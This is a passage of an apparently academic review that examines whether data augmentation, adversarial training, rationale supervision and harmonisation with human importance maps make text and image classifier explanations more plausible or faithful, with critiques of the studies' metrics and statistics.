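Chen and Ji's first method deletes words that appear in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives each word positive, negative and neutral scores. "I like this movie" becomes "I this movie". The second method uses a search algorithm to swap words for synonyms until the classifier's answer changes, then deletes the swapped words from the original review. In one review, changing the answer required replacing "problem", "film" and "care". "Film" expresses no sentiment, so this method removes some words that are important only to the classifier.

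The altered copies get a new label, AUG, which means neither positive nor negative. The classifier trains on both the originals and the copies, which should teach it that a review without its sentiment words has no sentiment. At test time, it ignores AUG and picks the more likely of positive and negative.

Chen and Ji tested a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, both older designs than BERT. Two of their datasets, SST and MR, contain film-review sentences of about 20 words, and the third, IMDB, full reviews averaging 268 words. On SST, the dictionary method added 1,624 copies to 6,920 training sentences.

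### The coherence score

To score explanations automatically, Chen and Ji add up the SentiWordNet scores of LIME's top words. The total suggests a sentiment $e_i$ for review *i*, which can be positive, negative or none. With $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's answer and $y_i$ for the correct one, the coherence score over *n* reviews is

$$\text{coherence}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\,e_i=\hat y_i\ \text{ or }\ (e_i=\text{none and }\hat y_i\neq y_i)\,\big].$$

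An explanation therefore counts as coherent if its words suggest the predicted label, or if they suggest nothing and the prediction is wrong.

The score doesn't measure whether the model used the words in the explanation. A program that listed dictionary words matching each prediction, without examining the model, would score close to 1. If the model relied on "film" to reach a correct answer, a faithful explanation would count as incoherent.

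The dictionary also misses words that people would count. Chen and Ji give "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" a total score of 0.625, which is the positive score of "truly" alone, so the first two words add nothing. "A", "moving" and "can" total 0, although most readers would take "moving" as praise.

### Results

The table shows each score before and after retraining with the dictionary method. The last column is for a different explanation method, which picks the words whose representation in the network is most similar to that of the whole review.

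| Data | Network | Accuracy | Coherence, LIME | Coherence, similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | CNN | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| SST | LSTM | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| MR | CNN | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| MR | LSTM | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.60 |
| IMDB | CNN | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.53 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.78 |

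Coherence rose in every row, and accuracy barely changed. Some of the gains are stronger evidence than others. SST has 1,821 test sentences, so the CNN's five-point gain there is about three standard errors, while the LSTM's one-point gain on MR is about half a standard error. Chen and Ji report a single figure for each setting and don't show how much it varies between training runs.

The dictionary method has an advantage because SentiWordNet supplies both the words to delete and the score. A classifier that learns to detect missing dictionary words will tend to do well on a test based on dictionary words. The synonym method avoids this overlap and still raised the CNN's coherence with LIME by two or three points, compared with three to five for the dictionary method. The overlap may therefore explain some of the dictionary method's gain, but probably not all of it.

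Seven graduate students judged LIME's explanations for 100 test reviews by the same two conditions, but decided for themselves what sentiment the words suggested instead of using the dictionary. The share of coherent explanations for the CNN rose from 0.85 to 0.92 on SST and from 0.84 to 0.90 on MR.

The sample is small, and Chen and Ji's description leaves it unclear whether they used 100 reviews per dataset or 100 in total. With 100 independent reviews per dataset, the gains are about 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors, or 2.0 for the two datasets combined. With 50 per dataset, they are 1.1 and 0.9.

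A paired analysis could give a different answer, because both versions of the CNN classified the same reviews. If seven of 100 SST explanations improved and none got worse, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If 15 improved and eight got worse, the totals would be the same, but the gain would be only 1.5 standard errors. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

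### A changed model or a changed response to deletions

Chen and Ji conclude that augmentation made the classifiers more explainable. They don't discuss another possible reason for the gains, that LIME's queries resemble the added training texts because both are reviews with words deleted. The classifiers may have changed mainly in how they respond to such texts, while judging complete reviews much as before.

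For example, suppose a classifier relies on "film" and gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive whether or not the word "moving" is present, so LIME gives "moving" a score near 0. The classifier is then retrained and learns to assign a third label, AUG, to texts without sentiment words. Deleting "moving" now raises the probability of AUG from 0 to 0.5, which lowers "positive" from 0.9 to 0.45 and "negative" from 0.1 to 0.05. LIME therefore gives "moving" a high score, even though "positive" is nine times as likely as "negative" with or without the word, and the choice between them doesn't depend on it.

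Chen and Ji applied LIME to the classifier's raw score for the predicted label instead of its probability, but the same effect can occur if the scores for "positive" and "negative" fall together. Applying LIME to the difference between the two scores would remove this effect without retraining.

Their LIME settings make the concern more serious. They weight each altered copy by $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where *d* is the cosine distance between the network's representations of the copy and the original, and they set $\sigma^2$ to 10. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so no copy gets a weight below 0.67, whereas LIME's default text version gives an empty text a weight of 0.0003. With their settings, a copy that has lost nearly all its words counts at least two-thirds as much as one that has lost a single word.

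The similarity method's results are evidence against this interpretation. The method deletes nothing from the review, yet its coherence also rose in every row, most of all for the CNN on IMDB, from 0.23 to 0.53. Retraining changed how at least that network represents complete reviews.

These results are consistent with a real change in the model, but they don't show that its choice between "positive" and "negative" depends more on sentiment words. In the other five rows, the gain was one to five points. The method feeds each word to the network on its own, which is also an unusual input. Training a network to separate real reviews from AUG copies could also lead it to represent real reviews by their sentiment words, even if its choice between the two labels still depends on other features.

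### Swapping sentences instead of deleting words

Augmentation with complete texts avoids the overlap with LIME's deletions. In counterfactual augmentation, each added text is an edited copy with a different label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) applies this method to beer and hotel reviews, using a model in which a selector picks one sentence and a classifier receives only that sentence. The selected sentence serves as the explanation, which is exact in one respect because the classifier can't have used any other sentence.

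A model that selects sentences to predict a rating can learn to select the wrong ones. In "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic", only the first sentence is about smell, but beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the taste sentence also predicts the smell rating. To counter this, Plyler and Chi copy reviews, replace the selected sentence in each copy with one from a review with the opposite rating, and flip the copy's label. They then retrain the model on the originals and copies, and repeat the process with the new selector.

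A simplified calculation shows why this can work even when the selector makes mistakes. Suppose the smell sentence always matches the label and the taste sentence matches it 90% of the time. Suppose also that the selector picks the taste sentence in 20% of reviews, and the edit replaces it with one that matches the flipped label.

| Share of reviews in which the sentence matches the label | Smell sentence | Taste sentence |
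|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 100% | 90% |
| Edited copies | 80% | 28% |
| Both together | 90% | 59% |

The gap between the two sentences grows from 10 points to 31, so the next selector should make fewer mistakes. But the gap shrinks if the first selector is wrong in more than about 42% of reviews. Plyler and Chi's analysis also requires the initial error to be below a threshold, although it allows for edits that insert a smell sentence in the wrong place, which do less harm.

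They measured the precision of the selected sentences against annotators' marks for the relevant aspect. The training data included no human marks. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Aspect | No augmentation | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5% | 62.9% | 66.6% |
| Beer: smell | 56.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Beer: palatability | 23.1% | 24.7% | 37.6% |
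| Hotel: location | 71.0% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Hotel: service | 66.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8% | 53.9% | 56.0% |

The results for smell and location are good evidence that augmentation can change what a model relies on, because a different sentence reached the classifier. But the benefit isn't dependable, since cleanliness didn't improve, and after repeated rounds the standard deviation between runs was 17 points for cleanliness and 21 for palatability. The tables report precision, not classification accuracy. They also don't show what LIME would find in an ordinary classifier, because the method depends on a model that selects its own evidence.

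In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) generate the edited texts by masking the words that matter, as chosen by a selector, and having a language model fill the gaps to suit a different label. With up to half the words masked, a separate classifier gave 93.2% of the edited film reviews the intended label, close to the 93.4% for edits written by people. Treviso and colleagues report that training with these texts made the selections agree better with human rationales and the model's outputs easier to predict. But they also penalised the selector for choosing different parts of the original and the edited text, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the extra data.

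### Training on human rationales

A more direct approach is to train the model on the words that people marked. The HateXplain paper does this by pushing the network's attention towards the highlighted words while it learns to classify posts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* lists the HateXplain results with and without this training. The table gives agreement as the area under the precision–recall curve. The recurrent network is an older design.

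| Network and explanation | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, attention | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.621 → 0.629 |
| Recurrent, LIME | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | 0.621 → 0.629 |
| BERT, attention | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.690 → 0.698 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.690 → 0.698 |

In the recurrent network, attention moved much closer to the human marks, but LIME's agreement with them rose by only 0.035. Training can apparently make attention look more human without much changing which words affect the output. In BERT, LIME's agreement with people fell slightly while its comprehensiveness rose, so whether the training seems to have succeeded depends on which measure is used.

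The 2025 work trains one attention head of BERT to match the human marks and then uses that head as the explanation. Accuracy was 0.696. The score for matching stretches of text rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT's attention to 0.539. But the area under the precision–recall curve fell from ordinary BERT's 0.778 to 0.753, and comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417. The large gain is on a measure close to the training target, so it shows that the head learned to reproduce annotators' marks, not that the classifier came to depend on those words.

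The choice of measure matters a great deal. In Muscato and colleagues' hate-speech results, the area under the precision–recall curve had a correlation of 0.50 with single-word F1 but only 0.01 with the score for matching stretches of text.

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) changed the training text rather than attention. Alongside ordinary training, they gave the model only the words people had marked and trained it to score these higher than random words from the same text. They trained about 30 versions of each model with different balances between the two goals.

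In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, LIME's agreement with people rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points out of 100, and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the ninth, a simple word-count model on hate speech, agreement rose by 7.0 points but accuracy fell by 9.4. Resck and colleagues chose which versions to report by looking at plots of test results, so the smaller gains may be partly luck.

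Faithfulness changed more than agreement did. For DistilBERT on hate speech, sufficiency improved by 0.25, comprehensiveness fell by 0.03 and agreement rose by 1.1 points. But a model trained on isolated words will do better on a sufficiency test even if it processes complete texts as before. Carton and colleagues similarly distinguish how well a model already performs on a rationale alone from how well it could perform after training on such fragments.

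Resck and colleagues respond to the objection that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. They argue that they change how the model decides, which should make a faithful explanation more plausible, and that they never adjust the explanation method to convince anyone. This is a reasonable defence of the aim, but it requires an explanation method that accurately reflects the change. They acknowledge that their approach assumes a perfectly faithful method and that none is apparent.

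Training classifiers on human rationales, the words people mark as evidence for a label, doesn't reliably improve classification. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports mixed results, with a benefit for BERT when the test texts came from a different domain than the training texts. A rationale's sufficiency score, which measures how well a model can classify from the rationale alone, didn't predict whether training on it would help.

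### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses complete texts, with slight changes that cause the model to make errors. Unlike Chen and Ji's synonym method, it normally keeps the changed texts and their correct labels. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) tested its effect on LIME explanations, using 1,000 altered copies of each text to produce them. Like Nguyen, it averaged the drop in the model's confidence across deletions of up to ten of LIME's top-ranked words. On three sentiment datasets, BERT's confidence dropped more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. RoBERTa's drops were far smaller than BERT's.

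*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) reports a similar result for networks that learn word masks during training. On most of the seven datasets, deleting the five words LIME ranked highest lowered these networks' confidence significantly more than it lowered that of ordinary networks.

These scores measure faithfulness, not agreement with people. They are also hard to compare between models without the kind of rescaling that Carton and colleagues used, because one model could score higher just by being more sensitive to missing words. Deleting ten random words from the texts given to both models would show how much of the difference comes from this sensitivity.

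### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

To find out whether augmentation changes the model or only its response to deletions, researchers could plant a token that matches the label in 90% of training reviews. The classifier could then use the token, the sentiment words or both. They would train it on four sets:

- the original reviews;
- the originals plus Chen and Ji's copies, with sentiment words deleted and the AUG label;
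- the originals plus copies with equally many random words deleted and the correct label kept;
- the originals plus complete copies with neutral words in place of the sentiment words, and the AUG label.

The third set trains the classifier on broken text but teaches it nothing new about sentiment. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that fine-tuned models on masked text to make removal tests valid. The fourth set teaches the classifier the same thing as Chen and Ji's copies, but its text has no gaps. Each version needs several training runs because models with the same accuracy can have contradictory attributions, as Madsen and colleagues note.

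The decisive test would run the classifier, without LIME, on complete reviews in which the token contradicts the sentiment words.

| Measurement, compared with training on the originals | If the model has changed | If only its response to deletions has changed |
|---|---|---|
| How often it follows the sentiment words in contradictory reviews | rises | stays the same |
| LIME's agreement with people when LIME deletes words | rises | rises |
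| LIME's agreement with people when natural replacements fill the gaps | rises | stays about the same |

The second row's result can't distinguish between the two explanations, and that row is the closest to what Chen and Ji measured with LIME. Annotators' marks should replace SentiWordNet in the second and third rows, so that the deletion list and the score no longer share a source. If students also rated the explanations, an unpaired comparison would need about 320 reviews per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.85 to 0.92.

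## Whether training changes agreement in image classifiers

Developers also train image classifiers on altered copies of pictures, often made by combining two of them, which tends to raise accuracy. *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Won, Bae and Kim, 2023) examines how this affects saliency maps.

### Mixing images and labels

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

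$$\tilde x=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_a+(1-\lambda)y_b.$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, Mixup blends a dog photograph and a cat photograph into a double exposure labelled 70% dog and 30% cat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and sets the label by area, so a cat patch covering 30% of a dog photograph produces the same label. PixMix blends a photograph with a pattern such as a fractal and keeps the original label. Won and colleagues also tested SaliencyMix, which pastes an eye-catching region instead of a random one, and RecursiveMix, which pastes in images that were mixed in the previous training step.

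The study compared six versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet. For each version, it measured the share of attribution that fell inside the box around the object, using 2,000 correctly classified photographs. The boxes covered between 10% and 50% of the picture, so a map that spread attribution evenly across the picture would score between 10% and 50%. The average in the last column of the table excludes guided backpropagation.

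| Training | Accuracy | Five methods, average | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Other four methods, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.3% | 0.559 | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.536 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 0.489 | 0.530 | 0.403 | 0.511 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.504 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.7% | 0.476 | 0.520 | 0.362 | 0.505 |
| RecursiveMix | 79.2% | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.532 | 0.530 |
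| PixMix | 77.4% | 0.524 | 0.462 | 0.658 | 0.491 |

Accuracy rose with every kind of mixing, and the average share inside the box fell. But much of the fall comes from guided backpropagation. Without that method, the average falls by 0.006 to 0.045 instead of 0.029 to 0.083. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Explainability* that guided backpropagation sends the derivative back through the network and sets it to zero wherever it turns negative, which makes the map cleaner. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, cite it among the methods that did poorly in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests.

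The choice of attribution method can also reverse the result, so a developer who used only one could conclude that mixing helps, hurts or makes little difference. With Grad-CAM, RecursiveMix put more attribution inside the box than ordinary training did. With SmoothGrad, all five kinds of mixing beat ordinary training on a second measure, which counts only pixels above a series of rising thresholds. Won and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

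Earlier studies reported that CutMix and SaliencyMix improved localisation. To measure this, the studies kept the part of the map above a threshold, drew the smallest box around it and compared that box with the annotators' box. This method ignores how strong the attribution is at each pixel, so a map that is brightest on the object and one that is brightest on the background beside it can get the same score. In Won and colleagues' examples, mixing images during training spread attribution over a wider area. A wider outline can fit the annotators' box better even if most of the additional attribution is outside the object.

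Each kind of mixing was tested with only one trained network, usually one released by the method's inventors. The published standard errors cover variation between photographs but not between training runs, so the smaller differences may not recur if the networks are retrained. Mixing had effects in the same direction on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Three versions of a mixing method designed for transformers raised the transformer's accuracy from 81.2% to about 82.3% and lowered the share inside the box from 0.432 to between 0.405 and 0.416.

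### What a box can measure

A bounding box shows where the object is, but not which parts people use to recognise it. People who recognise a dog by its face would not mark its whole body or the grass between its legs, yet attribution on the grass counts as correct if it is inside the box. An attribution map that highlights only the face gets the same score as one that highlights only the tail.

The object may also be the wrong part of a picture for a map to highlight. Won and colleagues trained classifiers on an artificial dataset in which objects such as dogs and pizzas are pasted at random into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Some classifiers had to name the scene, so the pasted object was no use to them. But Grad-CAM's maps for the scene classifier trained with Mixup concentrated on the object, even in pictures the classifier had labelled correctly. These maps would get a high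 box score. Won and colleagues show only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

No one in the study judged a map or marked an important region, so the fall shown in the table is weak evidence about agreement with people. A separate test is needed to show whether the maps also became less faithful.

### Correcting deletion scores for robustness

Deletion tests for images work much like those for text. Won and colleagues divided each picture into small squares and replaced them one at a time with a constant colour, starting with the square ranked lowest in the attribution map. They recorded the classifier's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should stay high until the important squares are replaced. The area under the curve of these scores measures the map's faithfulness.

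As with Chen and Ji's text classifiers, the result also depends on how well a classifier works when parts of its input are missing, so it can mislead researchers who compare classifiers. CutMix, for example, trains a network on pictures with a rectangle covered up.

Inter-Model Deletion, the correction that Won and colleagues propose, removes squares from the same picture in random order as well, and subtracts the second curve from the first:

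$$\text{score}=\int\big[f(x^{i}_{\text{lowest first}})-f(x^{i}_{\text{random}})\big]\,di,$$

where $x^i$ is the picture after *i* steps. They average over five random orders. The random curve doesn't depend on the map, so it measures only how well the classifier tolerates missing squares.

| Training | Lowest-ranked first | Random order | Difference | Difference divided by (100 − random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
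| No mixing | 68.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 | 0.62 |
| Mixup | 68.5 | 18.7 | 49.8 | 0.61 |
| CutMix | 65.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 | 0.57 |
| SaliencyMix | 66.3 | 20.5 | 45.8 | 0.58 |
| RecursiveMix | 73.8 | 21.2 | 52.6 | 0.67 |
| PixMix | 76.1 | 27.2 | 48.9 | 0.67 |

PixMix has the best uncorrected score but drops to fourth after the subtraction, because random deletion also affects it least. Ordinary training and RecursiveMix score about the same, and the other methods score significantly lower than ordinary training.

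Won and colleagues support the correction by reporting a correlation of 0.87 between the uncorrected scores and the random-order scores across the six ImageNet networks. That figure seems to be based on a mistake, because they give the average for ordinary training as 63.14, but the five scores behind it average 68.14. Using 68.14, the correlation is 0.75, which still supports the correction, although six networks are very few for a correlation. The mistake does not affect the corrected scores.

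Subtracting the random-deletion score may also correct too much, because a classifier that scores 27 under random deletion can gain at most 73 points, while one that scores 16 can gain 84. The last column of the table divides each gain by the largest possible gain, as Cohen's kappa does. On this measure, PixMix and RecursiveMix score higher than ordinary training. CutMix and SaliencyMix score lower on both measures, so the evidence that mixing made maps less faithful is strongest for them.

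### Whether mixed labels are to blame

Mixup blends both the images and the labels. To separate the two effects, Won and colleagues trained one version on blended images, each with only the label of the image that had the larger share, and another on unblended images with blended labels. The table gives each version's Inter-Model Deletion scores. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

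| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| Blended images, single label | 19.0 | 51.1 |
| Single image, blended labels | 13.4 | 45.7 |
| Both blended (Mixup) | 12.2 | 49.8 |

Mixing the labels lowered the score more than mixing the images did. Label smoothing, which takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes, also lowered the score, and more smoothing lowered it further. Won and colleagues conclude that label mixing causes more of the drop, and suggest mixing only the images in fields where explanations matter, such as medicine.

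However, both changes also make a classifier less confident, which by itself lowers the deletion score. Suppose label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ with *C* classes changes every probability from *p* to $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha/C$ and has no other effect. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the $\alpha/C$ term, so the score falls to $1-\alpha$ times its old value even though the map is just as faithful. Won and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for this. The next table shows how much of each method's score remained on CIFAR-10.

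| Smoothing | Expected from lower confidence alone | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | IBA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Lower confidence could explain the entire drop in scores for the three gradient methods. Scores for Grad-CAM and IBA, which perturbs the network's internal features, fell much more, so smoothing probably made their maps less faithful. On ImageNet, the average score across the five methods fell by less than lower confidence would predict at every smoothing strength. Dividing each curve by the classifier's starting probability would be an easy way to check how much of the drop comes from lower confidence.

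The share of attribution inside the box doesn't have this problem, but on this measure the evidence against mixed labels depends on guided backpropagation. Without guided backpropagation, the average share is 0.536 for ordinary training, 0.520 for blended images with single labels, and 0.51 for both blended labels and full Mixup. Labels alone also don't easily explain the result for PixMix, which never mixes labels but lowered Grad-CAM's share inside the box more than any other method did.

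In *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps* (2025), Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera compare Grad-CAM maps of the same pictures from two classifiers, one trained with augmentation and one without. This needs no bounding boxes or other annotation, so it can cover a large dataset. They tested seven kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10, including blurring, cropping and colour changes. Different kinds seemed to affect the maps in different ways, but they report difficulty getting clear answers from their measures.

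A difference between two maps shows that training changed something, but not whether the new map is closer to what people would mark. Two classifiers trained identically except for their random seeds will also produce somewhat different maps, so a change due to augmentation has to be larger than that to mean much. Dorneles and colleagues describe a version of CutMix that keeps one label for the combined picture, so their results for it don't test the claim about mixed labels.

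### Why adversarial training makes gradient maps cleaner

For images, adversarial training uses the small change to each picture that causes the most error. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training error and $\delta$ is the change to the picture.

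Gong and colleagues show why this affects saliency maps. For a small $\epsilon$, the error changes by about the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times its derivative. The worst change moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error, which adds

$$\epsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

Adversarial training is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the total size of the gradient. Like the lasso's penalty, it pushes small values to zero. A 224-by-224 picture has about 50,000 pixels. Derivatives of 0.001 at every pixel add as much to the penalty as derivatives of 0.05 at 1,000 pixels, so training favours dropping faint patterns spread over the whole picture if they contribute little to the classifier's accuracy. The resulting map has fewer scattered dots, so a person can more easily make out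 a shape.

The penalty contains nothing about objects or people. If a watermark reliably predicted the label, a classifier could keep its large derivatives there and lose them elsewhere, and its map would be clean but look wrong. The maps may also be more object-like because these classifiers rely more on shape. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) cites earlier work that found this greater reliance on shape.

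Removing a map's weaker values after training also makes it cleaner, but in an example from Gong and colleagues, this reduced the map's fidelity to the original gradient by more than 82%. Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the map's definition, so the cleaner map is still the classifier's actual gradient. However, the changed classifier is usually less accurate.

### How people rated the maps

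Bhusal and colleagues compared three versions of the same classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's early internal features. They used small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ten categories from ImageNet (ImageNette), and made attribution maps with plain and integrated gradients. They averaged their measurements over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

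They expected blurring to help because of how gradient maps become unstable. For a network with one layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, they derive the bound

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|\le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|,$$

where $\phi$ is the gradient map. The map can change a lot between two nearly identical pictures only if the output curve bends sharply ($H''$ is large) or the weights are large. Blurring the internal features should remove some of the sharp bends, although the bound itself doesn't cover deep networks.

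Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision then rated plain gradient maps for ten FMNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. Each student saw 60 maps, one from every version for each image, in random order and without knowing which version each came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

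| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output-side instability, FMNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
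| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Students who found it easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the image, and blurring reduced that sensitivity further. But adversarial training worsened output-side stability, which compares how much the map changes with how much the classifier's outputs change. A map scores badly on this measure if it changes while the outputs barely do. The score may have worsened partly because adversarial training is meant to keep outputs steady. If noise changes the map a little less than before and the outputs much less, the score gets worse even though the map is more stable. Blurring reversed about two thirds of the decline on FMNIST but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

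Most of the improvement in ratings came from adversarial training. Blurring added 0.34 to the rating for information and only 0.06 to the rating for trust. Even the highest average ratings were just above the middle of the scale. Students described the ordinary maps as too noisy and praised the blurred version because it "better matches the object". They seem to have judged the maps partly by comparing them with where they would have looked, as Yang and colleagues' theory of saliency maps predicts.

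The students also reported trusting the less accurate classifiers more. On CIFAR-10, the least trusted version was right about ten percentage points more often on unaltered pictures. Higher trust would be reasonable for someone worried about deliberate attacks, but the maps contained no information about such attacks.

The ratings also don't show that the maps became more faithful. In a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, plain gradients on CIFAR-10 scored 0.20 for the ordinary classifier and 0.23 for the adversarially trained one. On FMNIST, the scores were 0.22 and 0.21. Because these scores come from different classifiers, comparing them requires the kind of correction that Won and colleagues proposed. Bhusal and colleagues tested only gradient maps and say it is unclear whether their results extend to LIME or SHAP.

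### ClickMe and the fall in agreement

A more direct test needs people to mark what they rely on in far more photographs than the 100 in Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark. ClickMe, an online game, has collected such marks for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Players see a photograph and its category and paint over the parts that matter for recognising the object. A neural network tries to name the object as quickly as possible from the painted parts alone, which gives players a reason to start with the most informative parts. The value of each pixel in the finished map is the share of players who selected it.

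Players mostly chose parts of objects and left out the surroundings. For animals they favoured faces, and for tools the working part, such as the blade of a shovel. A box around the whole shovel would not show this preference for the blade.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks, using rank correlation across pixels. To measure how well people agreed with each other, they randomly split the players into two halves, correlated the halves' average maps and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.66, and they divided each network's correlation with the ClickMe maps by this mean.

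DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, at 38% of the human figure, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, had 22% agreement, the same as BagNet33, which is only 63% accurate.

The players' average map is little more than a blob in the middle of the picture, because photographers put things in the centre. Fel and colleagues correlated this average with the players' map for each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradient maps that matched the players' maps better than the average did.

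The human figure is also lower than the highest correlation a network could reach, because it compares two halves of the players, while Fel and colleagues compared the networks with the whole group. By the standard formula for this situation, a map that captured everything the players have in common would correlate at about 0.89 with the group's average. DenseNet121 reaches about 28% of that maximum, and the ranking of the networks stays the same.

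*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trade-off between accuracy and agreement remains when the maps are shrunk by a factor of 16. Shrinking averages out the fine speckle in plain gradient maps, so noisier maps in newer networks are a less likely explanation for the trade-off. However, Fel and colleagues used the same attribution method throughout, so gradients may still describe newer designs less well than older ones.

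### Training on human importance maps

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to agree with the players. Their neural harmoniser adds a term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\|\,z\big(P_i(g)\big)^+-z\big(P_i(\phi)\big)^+\Big\|^2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

Here *g* is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ the players' map of the same picture. $P_i$ blurs a map and shrinks it to the *i*-th of *N* sizes, so the two maps have to match in outline and in detail. The function *z* rescales a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because people's clicks and a network's derivatives have no common unit. The plus sign keeps only values above average, so the network isn't penalised for how it orders unimportant pixels. $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error, and the last term discourages large weights.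 For pictures without a ClickMe map, the network trains on the other terms alone.

After harmonising, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human figure (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its accuracy rose by 4%. Three convolutional networks also agreed with people much better, and all three were at least slightly more accurate.

The gain in accuracy may come partly from the training recipe. Fel and colleagues trained two of the convolutional networks the same way without the human maps and found that they matched their published accuracy, but they mention no such check for the transformer. The recipe included Mixup and label smoothing, so direct training on human maps outweighed any harm those do to saliency maps.

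How much a network gains depends on its design. *Adversarial alignment* (2023), which uses the same method on more networks, lists agreement of 45.0% for a harmonised ResNet-50, 52.3% for EfficientNet-B0 and up to 74.5% for a small ConvNeXt. The harmonised networks it lists are at most 78.6% accurate, while the best network without harmonising reached 85.8%. The harmonised networks agree with people more closely than other networks of similar accuracy do, but these results don't show that the most accurate classifiers can agree as closely.

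### Whether the gain carries over

A network trained to imitate ClickMe maps will naturally match other ClickMe maps well. Fel and colleagues measured agreement on pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which they had not used for training, but the maps for those pictures also came from the ClickMe game.

They therefore also used 200 other pictures from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which a second person rather than a network has to recognise the object. Harmonised networks again had both higher agreement and higher accuracy than their ordinary versions. This makes it unlikely that the networks had only learned quirks of ClickMe's artificial partner, though players do nearly the same thing in both games.

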